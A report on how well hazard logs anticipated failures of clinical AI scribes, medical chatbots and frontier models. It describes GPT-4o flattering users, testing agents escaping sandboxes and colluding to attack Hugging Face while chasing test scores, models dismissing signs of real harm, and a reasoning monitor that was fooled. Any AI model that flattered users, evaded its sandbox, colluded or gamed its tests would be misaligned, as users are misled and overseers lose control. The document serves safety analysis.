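The match also comes partly from how the studies were designed. The survey at Davis asked about inclusions, omissions, inventions and bias, and Asgari and colleagues counted inventions and omissions. The survey did not ask whether a note arrived too late or was too long to read. Comparing a note with its conversation would not reveal that the note had gone into another patient's record. These studies therefore measure how common the expected errors are, but they were unlikely to find an unexpected kind.

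The controls are weaker than they appear because most rows list clinician review. If a hazard log lists it against five hazards, all five become more dangerous when clinicians read less carefully. NHS England's report in the MHRA collection, on its own tool for summarising hospital notes, identifies a related gap in existing guidance, which only implicitly links failures such as invention, omission and over-reliance to particular controls. Each developer therefore has to work out which control is meant to stop which failure.

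### Old failures in a new form

Most of the failures predate language models. Handwritten notes omit information, and electronic records have long shown the wrong dose or the wrong patient. In the simulated medication histories in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, the scribe recorded nine dates of birth incorrectly and entered a prawn allergy as no known allergies. A hazard log for an ordinary record system would already list both hazards.

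An old control can still miss the new form. Checking the patient's identity can catch an entry in the wrong record. But at Davis, one draft note listed an anxiety drug that the patient's spouse was taking. The note was in the right record, so an identity check would have missed the error. The control has to establish whom each statement is about as well as whose record is open.

Mishearing has also changed. In the Dutch cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, the scribe turned the heart drug nebivolol into a sentence meaning "patient reports no fun". A clinician will probably notice such nonsense, but a plausible medicine substituted for another is harder to notice. In the medication histories, the scribe recorded a combination of dutasteride and tamsulosin as solifenacin and tamsulosin.

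Clinicians also write unsupported statements. When Asgari and colleagues had them write notes from the same kind of transcript, their notes contained slightly more unsupported statements than the model's, but fewer omissions. An earlier study they cite found about one error and four omissions in the average human-written note. A scribe could therefore make serious errors and still be safer than having clinicians write the notes. In *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) consider the safety of scribes an urgent, unanswered question. They call for evidence on what happens to patients when clinicians use scribes compared with other ways of taking notes.

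Unrequested functions are more clearly new. An older dictation program might misspell the name of a treatment, but it would not recommend one. Its accuracy also did not depend on written instructions that a developer could quickly change. The experiment with the list of facts showed that a sensible change to a language model's instructions can turn out badly, and neither hazard list includes such changes as a cause of error.

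A summary without errors may also influence a clinician. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, participants worried that reading the scribe's account would shape a clinician's reasoning too early. Both lists include over-reliance, but that usually means trusting output that is wrong. A complete and accurate summary that draws attention to the wrong problem would be a different hazard, though so far it is only a concern that participants raised in a simulation.

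### Chatbots

Public lists for clinical chatbots are less detailed than those for scribes. The American patient safety organisation ECRI ranks ten health technology hazards each year, and it put the misuse of AI chatbots first for 2026. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* notes that general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give expert-sounding answers but are not regulated as medical devices. Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard* reports that a chatbot wrongly approved a placement that would have put a patient at risk of burns.

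ECRI chooses the topics for its ranking from incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests, according to its *Examining the greatest health technology threats of 2026*. A match between the list and a known chatbot failure is therefore little evidence of foresight. The Betsy Lehman Center reports in *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* that ECRI tested only general chatbots and excluded products designed for health care, such as ChatGPT Health. ECRI recommends training, audits, oversight committees and checking answers with someone knowledgeable. These precautions rely on people, much like the main control for scribes.

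Developers have tried to build controls into the product instead. SmartGuideline, a chatbot for clinicians, answers questions from official British treatment guidelines and declines when it cannot find the information. The MHRA workshop compared it with an ordinary GPT model:

| | SmartGuideline | Ordinary GPT model |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 333 | 80 |
| Invented content that could mislead a clinician | 0 | 6 (7.5%) |
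| Failed to answer although the information was available | 35 (10.5%) | 0 |

By the rule of three, the result for SmartGuideline suggests that fewer than about 1 per cent of its answers to similar questions would contain a dangerous invention. But the safeguard probably caused most of the 35 failures to answer, so a control against one listed hazard made another more common. Workshop participants argued that missing information can do as much harm as false information, especially if clinicians don't know that anything is missing. SmartGuideline's refusals are less dangerous in this respect than a gap in a scribe's note, because the clinician can see that the question is unanswered, although they might conclude that no guideline exists.

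The online health company Numan has a chatbot, Nu, that coaches patients on weight loss. Numan intends Nu to give general advice on diet and exercise, but was considering whether it should also explain blood tests. When Numan presented these plans at an MHRA workshop, participants thought disclaimers would probably not be enough if Nu's design encouraged patients to rely on its interpretation. A hazard log that listed a disclaimer as the control would therefore count as a match by control, even though the disclaimer would offer patients little protection.

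### What became clear only in use

The safeguards in TORTUS worked less well in real consultations than in acted ones. They reduced the share of drafts with unsupported statements that could affect care from 56 to 10 per cent in acted consultations, but from 39 to 20 per cent in real ones. A hospital that combined the rate without safeguards from real use with the effect of the safeguards from the acted test would have expected about 7 per cent of drafts to have such a statement (39 × 10 ÷ 56). The actual figure was nearly three times as high. The hospital would have identified the hazard and the control correctly but greatly underestimated the residual risk.

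Part of the difference comes from the test's design. Tortus AI inserted instructions into every acted consultation, some meant to push the scribe beyond its purpose. NHS England had listed this hazard, and one of Tortus AI's two safeguards, which blocks such instructions, helped in the acted test. It had no measurable effect in real use because clinicians rarely gave such instructions, and only about 15 per cent of clinicians added any text at all. The model itself invented most of the statements that fell outside the product's purpose. Real recordings and notes also varied more than acted ones, which probably made the task harder.

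Unapproved use became a practical problem soon after the first guidance. According to SSLMCS, an organisation for general practitioners, NHS England warned in June 2025 that suppliers were marketing scribes that did not meet its standards, and told practitioners not to use them. This hazard is hard to record in a local log, because an organisation will not have written a log for a product it doesn't know its staff use.

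Both lists included over-reliance, but neither gave a rate for it. At Davis, physicians left 143 of the scribe's 960 drafts (14.9 per cent) unedited. The median draft had 9 per cent of its words changed, and averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent. These figures do not show that anyone skipped the check, because the physicians had no concerns about 68 per cent of the drafts they rated, and an unedited draft may have needed no changes. If the 143 were typical of all drafts, about eight would have contained a potentially serious error, but the number would be close to zero if physicians left only correct drafts unedited.

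The pilot was also too short to show whether clinicians check less carefully as they get used to a scribe. Taylor and colleagues expect that physicians' behaviour may change and recommend tracking the share of unedited notes over time. Less editing could mean better drafts or less careful reading, so that figure would be hard to interpret alone. They plan to combine it with physicians' ratings of quality. For its own summarising tool, NHS England proposes recording how much clinicians edit and how long they spend on each review. It concludes that over-reliance is measurable in principle but that measuring it needs long-term data from real use. People therefore foresaw the hazard of declining checks, but these studies do not establish how often it occurs.

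Incident reports may not fill this gap. NHS England asks organisations to report safety concerns about scribes through their usual incident systems, and concerns about medical devices through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. Participants in the MHRA workshop thought many clinicians might not know that the scheme covers software and AI. Even a reported error can be hard to trace. To protect patients' privacy, Tortus AI does not routinely keep recordings, transcripts or notes, and within 14 days it deletes the drafts that its quality checks flag. If a pharmacist discovers a wrong dose three weeks after the consultation, nobody can compare the note with what the patient said, or tell whether the scribe transcribed the dose incorrectly or generated one that was never mentioned.

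## Were the failures of general-purpose models and agents listed in advance?

The lists for general-purpose models are broader than those for AI scribes. They mostly cover a few kinds of catastrophe and the abilities that could lead to them. By 2026 several of these lists were old enough to compare with real incidents, including a chatbot that flattered its users after an update and cyberattacks on real organisations by AI agents that developers were testing.

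### What was on the lists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a risk only if someone can describe a plausible path to such harm and measure the ability behind it. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Each ability has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

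Five "research categories" cover dangers that OpenAI wants to study although they do not meet these criteria. Four concern the model's own conduct: working for long periods without direction, underperforming in safety tests, copying itself and resisting shutdown, and undermining its safeguards. The fifth is nuclear and radiological weapons.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are built on similar thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks and requires developers who sign it to look for others. OpenAI wrote a second list, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to meet that code. It uses the code's four headings and a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

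Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiled their AI Risk Repository by gathering every risk they could find in earlier lists, rather than selecting the gravest ones.

| List | Version | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | First version, August 2024 | 777 risks from 43 earlier lists, in 7 domains and 23 subdomains |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement; five research categories |
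| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research and development; cyber operations under review |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control; a duty to look for others |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3, September 2025 | The same weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and development; an exploratory approach to misaligned models |
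| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | The EU code's four named risks |

None of the incidents below is known to have killed anyone or cost anything near a billion dollars, so they are too small to meet the developers' own thresholds for the lists. A comparison is useful only if it checks for the same kind of event, regardless of size.

### The over-agreeable update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and then restored the previous version.

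OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed it in relation to GPT-4o for some time. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not cover this failure. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework's categories because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. The old category would have fit only loosely, since it concerned models that change people's minds, and the updated model mostly agreed with users.

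The cause was partly known. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) had shown that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, so training on their preferences can encourage flattery. Anyone who knew that work could have listed user ratings as a cause, but the interaction between several harmless-looking changes was harder to foresee.

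OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch and could have caught the interaction then, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to win approval was likely to get good ones.

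### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, including an unreleased one, could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some got around both restrictions, and over several days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

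OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had described this kind of event almost fifteen months earlier. Under cybersecurity, it warns that a capable model that can also act alone for long periods might bypass safeguards "such as sandboxing or monitoring services" (a sandbox is an isolated computer environment). The Frontier Governance Framework also lists evading a developer's controls, under loss of control. It is weaker evidence of foresight because OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, two days after agents in an earlier training run had first reached the internet without permission.

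The match by cause is much weaker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind the break-in:

- Agents tried to cheat on their tasks, which researchers call reward hacking.
- They kept going when a task seemed impossible.
- They communicated without permission.
- They adopted goals from one another.

None of the four is a category in the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had written about reward hacking a decade earlier. The framework mentions a model colluding with the models that oversee it, but not hundreds of agents with separate tasks working together.

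OpenAI's technical report on the incident similarly advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that the attackers' ability to coordinate will limit it. Specialists outside OpenAI had gaps in their lists too. Shostack + Associates' *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, by the creators of a list of AI threats, raises the question of whether a future version of that list will need an entry for models that pursue test scores at any cost. The MIT researchers came closer in 2025, when they added a subdomain for risks from multiple interacting agents.

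A team could easily have listed one cause in advance, "an agent with an impossible task looks for an answer outside the test", without knowing anything about how the agents would get out. The test's creators had said that some of its 898 tasks might be impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one (93/198 divided by 7/700).

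### Safeguards that existed on paper

The Preparedness Framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. These include limits on internet access, restricted permissions, and a second AI that monitors the agent. Any of these could have stopped the break-in if it had worked as described, so the incident matches the listed controls. But the isolation failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws in it, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off other safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

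OpenAI later tested those missing safeguards. It found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold, and that the automatic reviewer in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These results come from OpenAI alone, since METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

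It is also doubtful whether the framework required such safeguards in a test. For models at the High level in cybersecurity, it calls for protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", and it is not clear that an evaluation counts as one. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written when version 2 appeared, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models in internal use but called the proposed safeguards inadequate. This criticism did not describe anything like the break-in, but it correctly identified the weak part of the framework.

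OpenAI also had warnings between the framework's publication and the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to a running test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of the communication. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In hazard-log terms, agents communicating without permission was an unlisted hazard until May. After that, someone knew about it, but this knowledge did not reach the people deciding whether the tests were safe to run.

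### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a security exercise. It later found a fourth. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it changed its view and named two faults in the models. Biased reasoning led them to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they pursued the task recklessly.

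This change affects which entry a reviewer would look for when matching the incident to a list. In early August, the reviewer would have looked for an entry about a test connected to the internet by mistake, but by mid-September, for one about a model that dismisses evidence of real harm. Both causes were necessary for the harm to occur.

Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. One model had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Another had recklessly searched for users' credentials. The company therefore regards the incidents as more severe cases of known failures, but it says its pre-release testing "did not anticipate them". It had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no intended solution within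 its scope.

Ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal the problem. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried the same risk, a test of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including one of them. But the risk was much higher in a situation that nobody had thought to set up. In Anthropic's simulation of the most serious incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. One well-chosen entry in a hazard list would have helped more here than thousands of extra runs.

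Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Filters that ship with its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents, and a filter in its coding product would have blocked two of them. The company had left such safeguards off, as is standard in these tests.

New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event did worse. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. The control "a second AI reviews the model's reasoning" would therefore have failed in the worst of the main cases, even though it would look sound in a hazard log.

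OpenAI and Anthropic ran these security tests because they had listed cyberattacks as a danger and wanted to know how capable their models were. To measure this properly, they had to switch safeguards off and give the models hard targets. The tests therefore created a hazard of their own, which the developers' categories did not name. Other lists also included few hazards that arise before a system's release. In the first version of the MIT repository, about 65 per cent of the risks arose after release and only about 10 per cent before it.

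### A result that surprised researchers

Researchers find some failures before they cause an incident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans.

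There is unusually good evidence that experts had not expected this. Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Their ratings are not quite recorded predictions, because the list suggested results they might never have thought of, though if anything that should have made the real results seem less strange. The ratings are still better evidence than answers collected afterwards, when many people would say they had suspected it all along.

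Several lists included misalignment, the broad class that covers a model turning hostile, but not the cause. Publication did not immediately change how OpenAI's framework treated retraining. Version 2, which appeared about two months later, states that a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. A model that has learned to write insecure code may behave much worse without being more capable, so that rule would not prompt a new check.

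Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. Making such a prediction requires already knowing that emergent misalignment exists.

### The cases side by side

The table shows how each case rates against what the developers had written down beforehand. The ratings are judgements based on published accounts, and another reader could reasonably rate several cases differently.

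| Case | Match by harm | Match by cause | Match by control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes in the Model Spec; no in the Preparedness Framework | Partly: others had shown that ratings can reward flattery, but not that these changes would combine | Partly: expert testers raised a concern, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Yes: a model bypasses its sandbox or monitoring | Mostly no: the framework names neither impossible tasks nor cooperation among separate agents | Yes on paper: isolation failed, and other safeguards were off |
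| Anthropic's incidents, disclosed July to September 2026 | Partly: system cards described reckless actions, but not attacks on real organisations during a test | Partly: biased reasoning and recklessness, in milder forms | Yes on paper: the tests should have had no internet access |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training, 2025 | Only as a misaligned model | No | No: OpenAI's rule for retrained models looked at ability, not conduct |

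As with clinical scribes, the hazard logs matched the harms better than the causes. The matches make the controls look more effective than they were, because in two of the four cases the matching control was broken or missing when the failure happened.

This section covers these four cases because they became well known and the companies explained them in detail, so they can't be used to estimate what share of failures were listed in advance. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Without such a log, nobody can say whether the well-known incidents were anticipated better or worse than the rest.

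### Sorting incidents into a risk list

The MIT researchers' AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms, into the repository's categories. It shows which kinds of risk people report most, but not whether anyone foresaw the incidents.

An incident report can match a category in the repository even if nobody anticipated the failure. Many of the reports describe incidents older than the repository, and the lists that went into it drew on some of the same events. Broad categories also make matches easy, since a subdomain for false or misleading information will fit almost any chatbot error. A classifier that has to pick a category for every report will find a match even for incidents that nobody imagined.

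A fair coverage figure would again require a dated list, only incidents that happened after that date, and a classifier that is allowed to answer "none of these". The figure would still depend heavily on what counts as a match. Suppose 400 incidents happen after a list's date, of which 380 fit one of its broad domains, 240 fit a specific risk, and 60 fit a risk whose entry also names the cause. Coverage would then be 95, 60 or 15 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the cases above suggest a similar gap.

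### Hindsight

Knowing how something turned out makes it seem more predictable than it was. In an experiment, Fischhoff (1975) had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them that it had ended in a particular way. They rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when it was false.

The same effect casts doubt on every "yes" in the table. Anyone who has heard about the Hugging Face break-in and then reads the Preparedness Framework will notice the line about sandboxing and monitoring, because it now seems to predict the break-in. In April 2025 the line was the second paragraph in one cell of a long table, beside entries on novel pathogens, attacks on critical systems and runaway AI research. A reader at the time would have had no reason to pick it out.

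Experts' surprise is a partial check on whether the failures were foreseen. One of METR and Redwood Research's investigators, who studied the agents' behavior, called the incident "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence and gave part of her article to what had surprised her. The class of event may still have been foreseen, because people can expect a model to escape a test some day and still be astonished when hundreds of agents do it together.

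Tests of controls after the event have a similar weakness. OpenAI used its findings from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising the behaviour in the incident, and Anthropic has added tests aimed at its own four cases. Success on the cases that inspired a tool is weak evidence that it will work on the next one. Results for safeguards already in the companies' products are more convincing, because nobody designed them with these incidents in mind.

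### Is a broad entry worth having?

Defenders of the frameworks can reply that the frameworks were never meant to predict particular incidents. A broad category such as cybersecurity is useful if it leads a company to measure the danger and decide beforehand how to respond.

One good example is the Critical level of cyber ability that OpenAI defined in April 2025. One way to reach it was to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. At that level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging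 Face* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and stopped a significant amount of research on Astra until it could meet a stricter security standard. The break-in contributed to the wider tightening, so the framework was not the only cause. But OpenAI had first told Axios about pausing some work after assessing Astra's cyber ability, the response the entry was meant to prompt.

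One weakness of the example is that the framework left the safeguards for the Critical level to be worked out later. OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached it, the company was still rewriting the document.

OpenAI had described sycophancy far more specifically than the cyber hazard. The Model Spec set out what the model should not do, and staff had discussed the risk. But OpenAI had not assigned the hazard a test, a threshold or a person with the power to stop the launch, and it released the update to ChatGPT's users. The cyber entry was vague about how things would go wrong, but it came with measurements and an instruction to stop. That made it more useful than the sycophancy warning, at least for the danger it described. It did not make the measurements themselves safe to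 carry out.

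## What protects against hazards that nobody listed?

A team with an incomplete hazard log can search again by a different method, learn from incidents, add controls that work even against unforeseen hazards, or ask a language model what people have overlooked. Researchers have tried all four but have rarely measured how many missing hazards each one catches.

### Searching for unsafe decisions

Analysts use FMEA to find steps that can fail, and STPA to find when the decisions and commands that keep a system safe could be dangerous even though every part works as designed. STPA has four stages, which the general practice in the invented AI scribe example could follow.

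The team begins with the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Both lists are short. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a radiotherapy technique, lists four losses and 12 hazards. For the scribe, one loss would be an injury from the wrong treatment, and a hazard leading to it would be a clinician relying on an incorrect record.

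Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs what and what information they get back. The clinician approves notes, the practice's safety officer can change the settings or withdraw the scribe, and the manufacturer updates the software. As feedback, the clinician sees the draft, the safety officer receives incident reports, and the manufacturer sees how much clinicians edit. Official guidance can help fill in the diagram. For example, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) advises clinicians to know where they are responsible for authorising the final record and how to recognise poor performance, such as invented content.

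For every action on the diagram, the team then asks four questions:

| Question | The clinician approves the note | The manufacturer removes a warning |
|---|---|---|
| What if nobody does it? | The note stays a draft, and the next doctor never sees it | False alarms continue, and clinicians learn to ignore the real ones |
| What if someone does it when it is unsafe? | A wrong dose enters the record | The warning was still catching errors that clinicians no longer noticed |
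| What if it happens too early or too late? | The clinician approves 20 notes in the evening, after forgetting the details | The manufacturer has not yet tested the drafts without the warning |
| What if it stops too soon or lasts too long? | The clinician stops reading after the first page | The warning stays off after an update makes it necessary again |

The loss scenarios come last and explain why someone would take the unsafe action. Suppose clinicians complain about the scribe's dose warnings. Busy clinicians have also begun to approve drafts unread, so the share of drafts they edit has fallen from 60 to 30 per cent. The manufacturer wrongly concludes from this fall that the drafts have improved, and removes the warnings. This takes away the last effective check, although nothing in the system has broken.

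The team would probably miss this in an FMEA that follows a note from the recording to the record, because a manufacturer's decision months later is not a step in writing a note. The team might list "clinician does not read the draft" and "no dose warning appears" as separate failures without noticing that the first can lead to the second. Once the team sees the connection, it can ask the manufacturer not to treat few edits as proof of accuracy, and to test how well clinicians check notes by planting errors in them.

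A team using STPA would also miss the hazard if it left the manufacturer off the diagram. STPA makes the team less likely to overlook an interaction between the people and systems on the diagram, but the team still has to decide who and what to include.

### What STPA has found

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, recommends it for health IT. *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)*, by Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, defines a hazard by a component, an action and the context that makes the action unsafe. Prescribing a drug, for example, becomes a hazard when the patient is allergic to it. The paper also distinguishes safety from reliability. Software can be perfectly reliable and still dangerous if bad design means it never passes allergies on to the pharmacist.

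An STPA of the decision support software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which alerts clinicians to possible problems, reportedly revealed many flaws. For instance, staff record the reason for each alert rule when they approve it but do not link the reason to the rule, so whoever changes the rule later may not find out its purpose. *System Safety for Health Information Technology* (2025), on the same software, puts unused, delayed and missing feedback first among the systemic problems. A presentation, *STPA Applied to Health Information Systems* (2025), gives an example of an unsafe omission where the IT team never creates an alert for patients who have been taking a drug without the recommended laboratory test.

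These are plausible weaknesses, but the department partly funded the work, the method's own developer took part, and finding a flaw is different from predicting an incident. Independent comparisons are scarce. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found 62 studies, six of which used STPA. Only one of the 62, by Pawlicki and colleagues in 2016, applied both STPA and FMEA to the same treatment. The FMEA listed 132 failure modes, and the STPA listed 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them.

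The larger number does not make STPA better, because a scenario is more detailed than a failure mode, and several scenarios may lead to the same unsafe action. Hindmarsh and colleagues conclude only that the methods focus on different aspects of risk and can find different causes. That is a reason to use both when the stakes justify the time.

An STPA from Massachusetts General Hospital hints that the method catches what FMEA teams overlooked. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) examined a treatment in which staff adjust the radiation plan at every session. They checked 119 control actions and found 496 ways these could be unsafe. Distraction or accidental omission was the most frequent cause, at 20 per cent, and 61 per cent of the hazards they assigned concerned delays or strain on the workflow.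 The FMEA teams in the hospital comparisons had also missed omissions and delays most often.

STPA's questions make a team consider omissions and delays at every action. A facilitator could ask the same questions in an FMEA, so the advantage may come more from the questions than from the theory. The analysis took monthly meetings for a year, with several hours of work per person in between. Treatments began before the analysis was finished, so the list partly reflects experience, and Foote and colleagues could not measure whether their new precautions reduced errors.

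*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, including a generative model, and found that the method needed only a few adaptations. Mylius applied STPA to a scenario in which an AI agent does research inside the company that built it and might leak confidential code. His list of unsafe actions includes staff delaying a shutdown after the agent attempts a leak, perhaps because managers want to finish a project or because security staff lack the authority to insist.

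In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, less than a year after Mylius revised that paper, on-call staff at OpenAI saw no need to stop a test that had set off an alert. Letting the test continue closely matches an unsafe action on his list, but the cause fits less well, since OpenAI's account suggests that people misunderstood the warnings more than they gave in to pressure. His analysis also would not have covered the event, because it excluded testing before deployment and the break-in happened during a test.

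Mylius cites a pilot at Google as evidence that STPA need not be expensive. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, according to an estimate made after those incidents. None of these studies took a finished STPA and counted how many later incidents it had predicted.

### Learning from incidents

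If no search finds everything, a team can at least make sure that each failure improves the log. This requires several people to act in turn:

| Who acts | What they do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Notices a problem and reports it | The problem looks normal, or there is no time |
| Local safety officer | Checks whether the log lists the hazard and whether its scores still hold | The hospital has no log, or the officer has too many systems |
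| Local safety officer | Tells the manufacturer about faults that could affect others | The officer takes the fault for a local one |
| Manufacturer | Finds the cause, and changes the product and its own log | One report does not seem worth investigating |
| Manufacturer | Warns its other customers | It fears for its reputation |
| Safety officers elsewhere | Look for the same fault and update their logs | Nobody reads the warning |

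In *Clinical Safety Fundamentals*, Pavard (2025) describes this division of work under the English standards. He is a safety officer at a consultancy that sells help with it. He says a complaint from several organisations carries much more weight than a complaint from one, and he recommends logging the workarounds that staff invent for awkward software, since these can be dangerous even if nobody has been harmed yet. Leveson and colleagues would add the task of working out, after an incident, why the hazard analysis missed it, so that the next analysis is better.

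*Commissioning a standalone adaptive radiotherapy linac in a multi‐vendor environment* describes how a clinic traced a repeated error to its cause and corrected it. Several times in the first six months, staff set up ordinary treatments as adaptive ones, which need a new plan at every session. The clinic found that the software listed templates alphabetically, so the adaptive ones, whose names began with "ART", came first and staff picked them by accident. The clinic removed these templates, later brought them back under the label "Adaptive", and taught staff how to spot the error. The new label also starts with A, so the remedy depends on staff reading the label.

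University Hospital Würzburg in Germany identified 122 failure modes before it began adaptive radiotherapy, then checked the whole list against what went wrong in the first year. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff recorded 126 irregularities that year, 66 of them in adaptive treatments. Routine checks caught most of them. Many were on the original list, but some were not. In one case, the area to be treated had become slightly too long for the machine to cover with the existing plan.

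The experience changed the ranking of failure modes more than it changed the list itself. Of the 20 that ranked highest after a year, only seven had been in the original top 20, while eleven had ranked lower and two were new. The team had also changed its scoring scale, which may explain some of the changes in rank.

Both new entries came from precautions. Two systems were poorly connected, so staff had to record each treatment by hand in the second one. In ordinary treatments on the same machine, they forgot to do so at least 27 times in a year, and attempts to correct the record the next day sometimes created another error that was especially hard to detect.

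Such precautions are typical. In the review by Hindmarsh and colleagues, 62 per cent of the studies recommended new or changed procedures, 54 per cent checks and 44 per cent training. Most of these measures added work, and very few studies proposed redesigning the process to remove the source of an error. If a hospital adds a check after every incident, its staff will eventually have less time for each check. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* showed that a hazard list can keep growing as new reports come in, but a longer list leaves staff with even less time unless someone also removes checks that no longer help.

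Comments from users could supplement formal reports about AI scribes. Murray, Yazdany and Chen (2025) studied feedback that clinicians in a large American hospital system had submitted about their scribe, and found signs of several risks to patients, chiefly from transcription errors about medication and treatment. Language models could also speed up the reading of reports. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) cites a study in which models analysed the causes of clinical incidents and matched experts' analyses with over 90 per cent accuracy.

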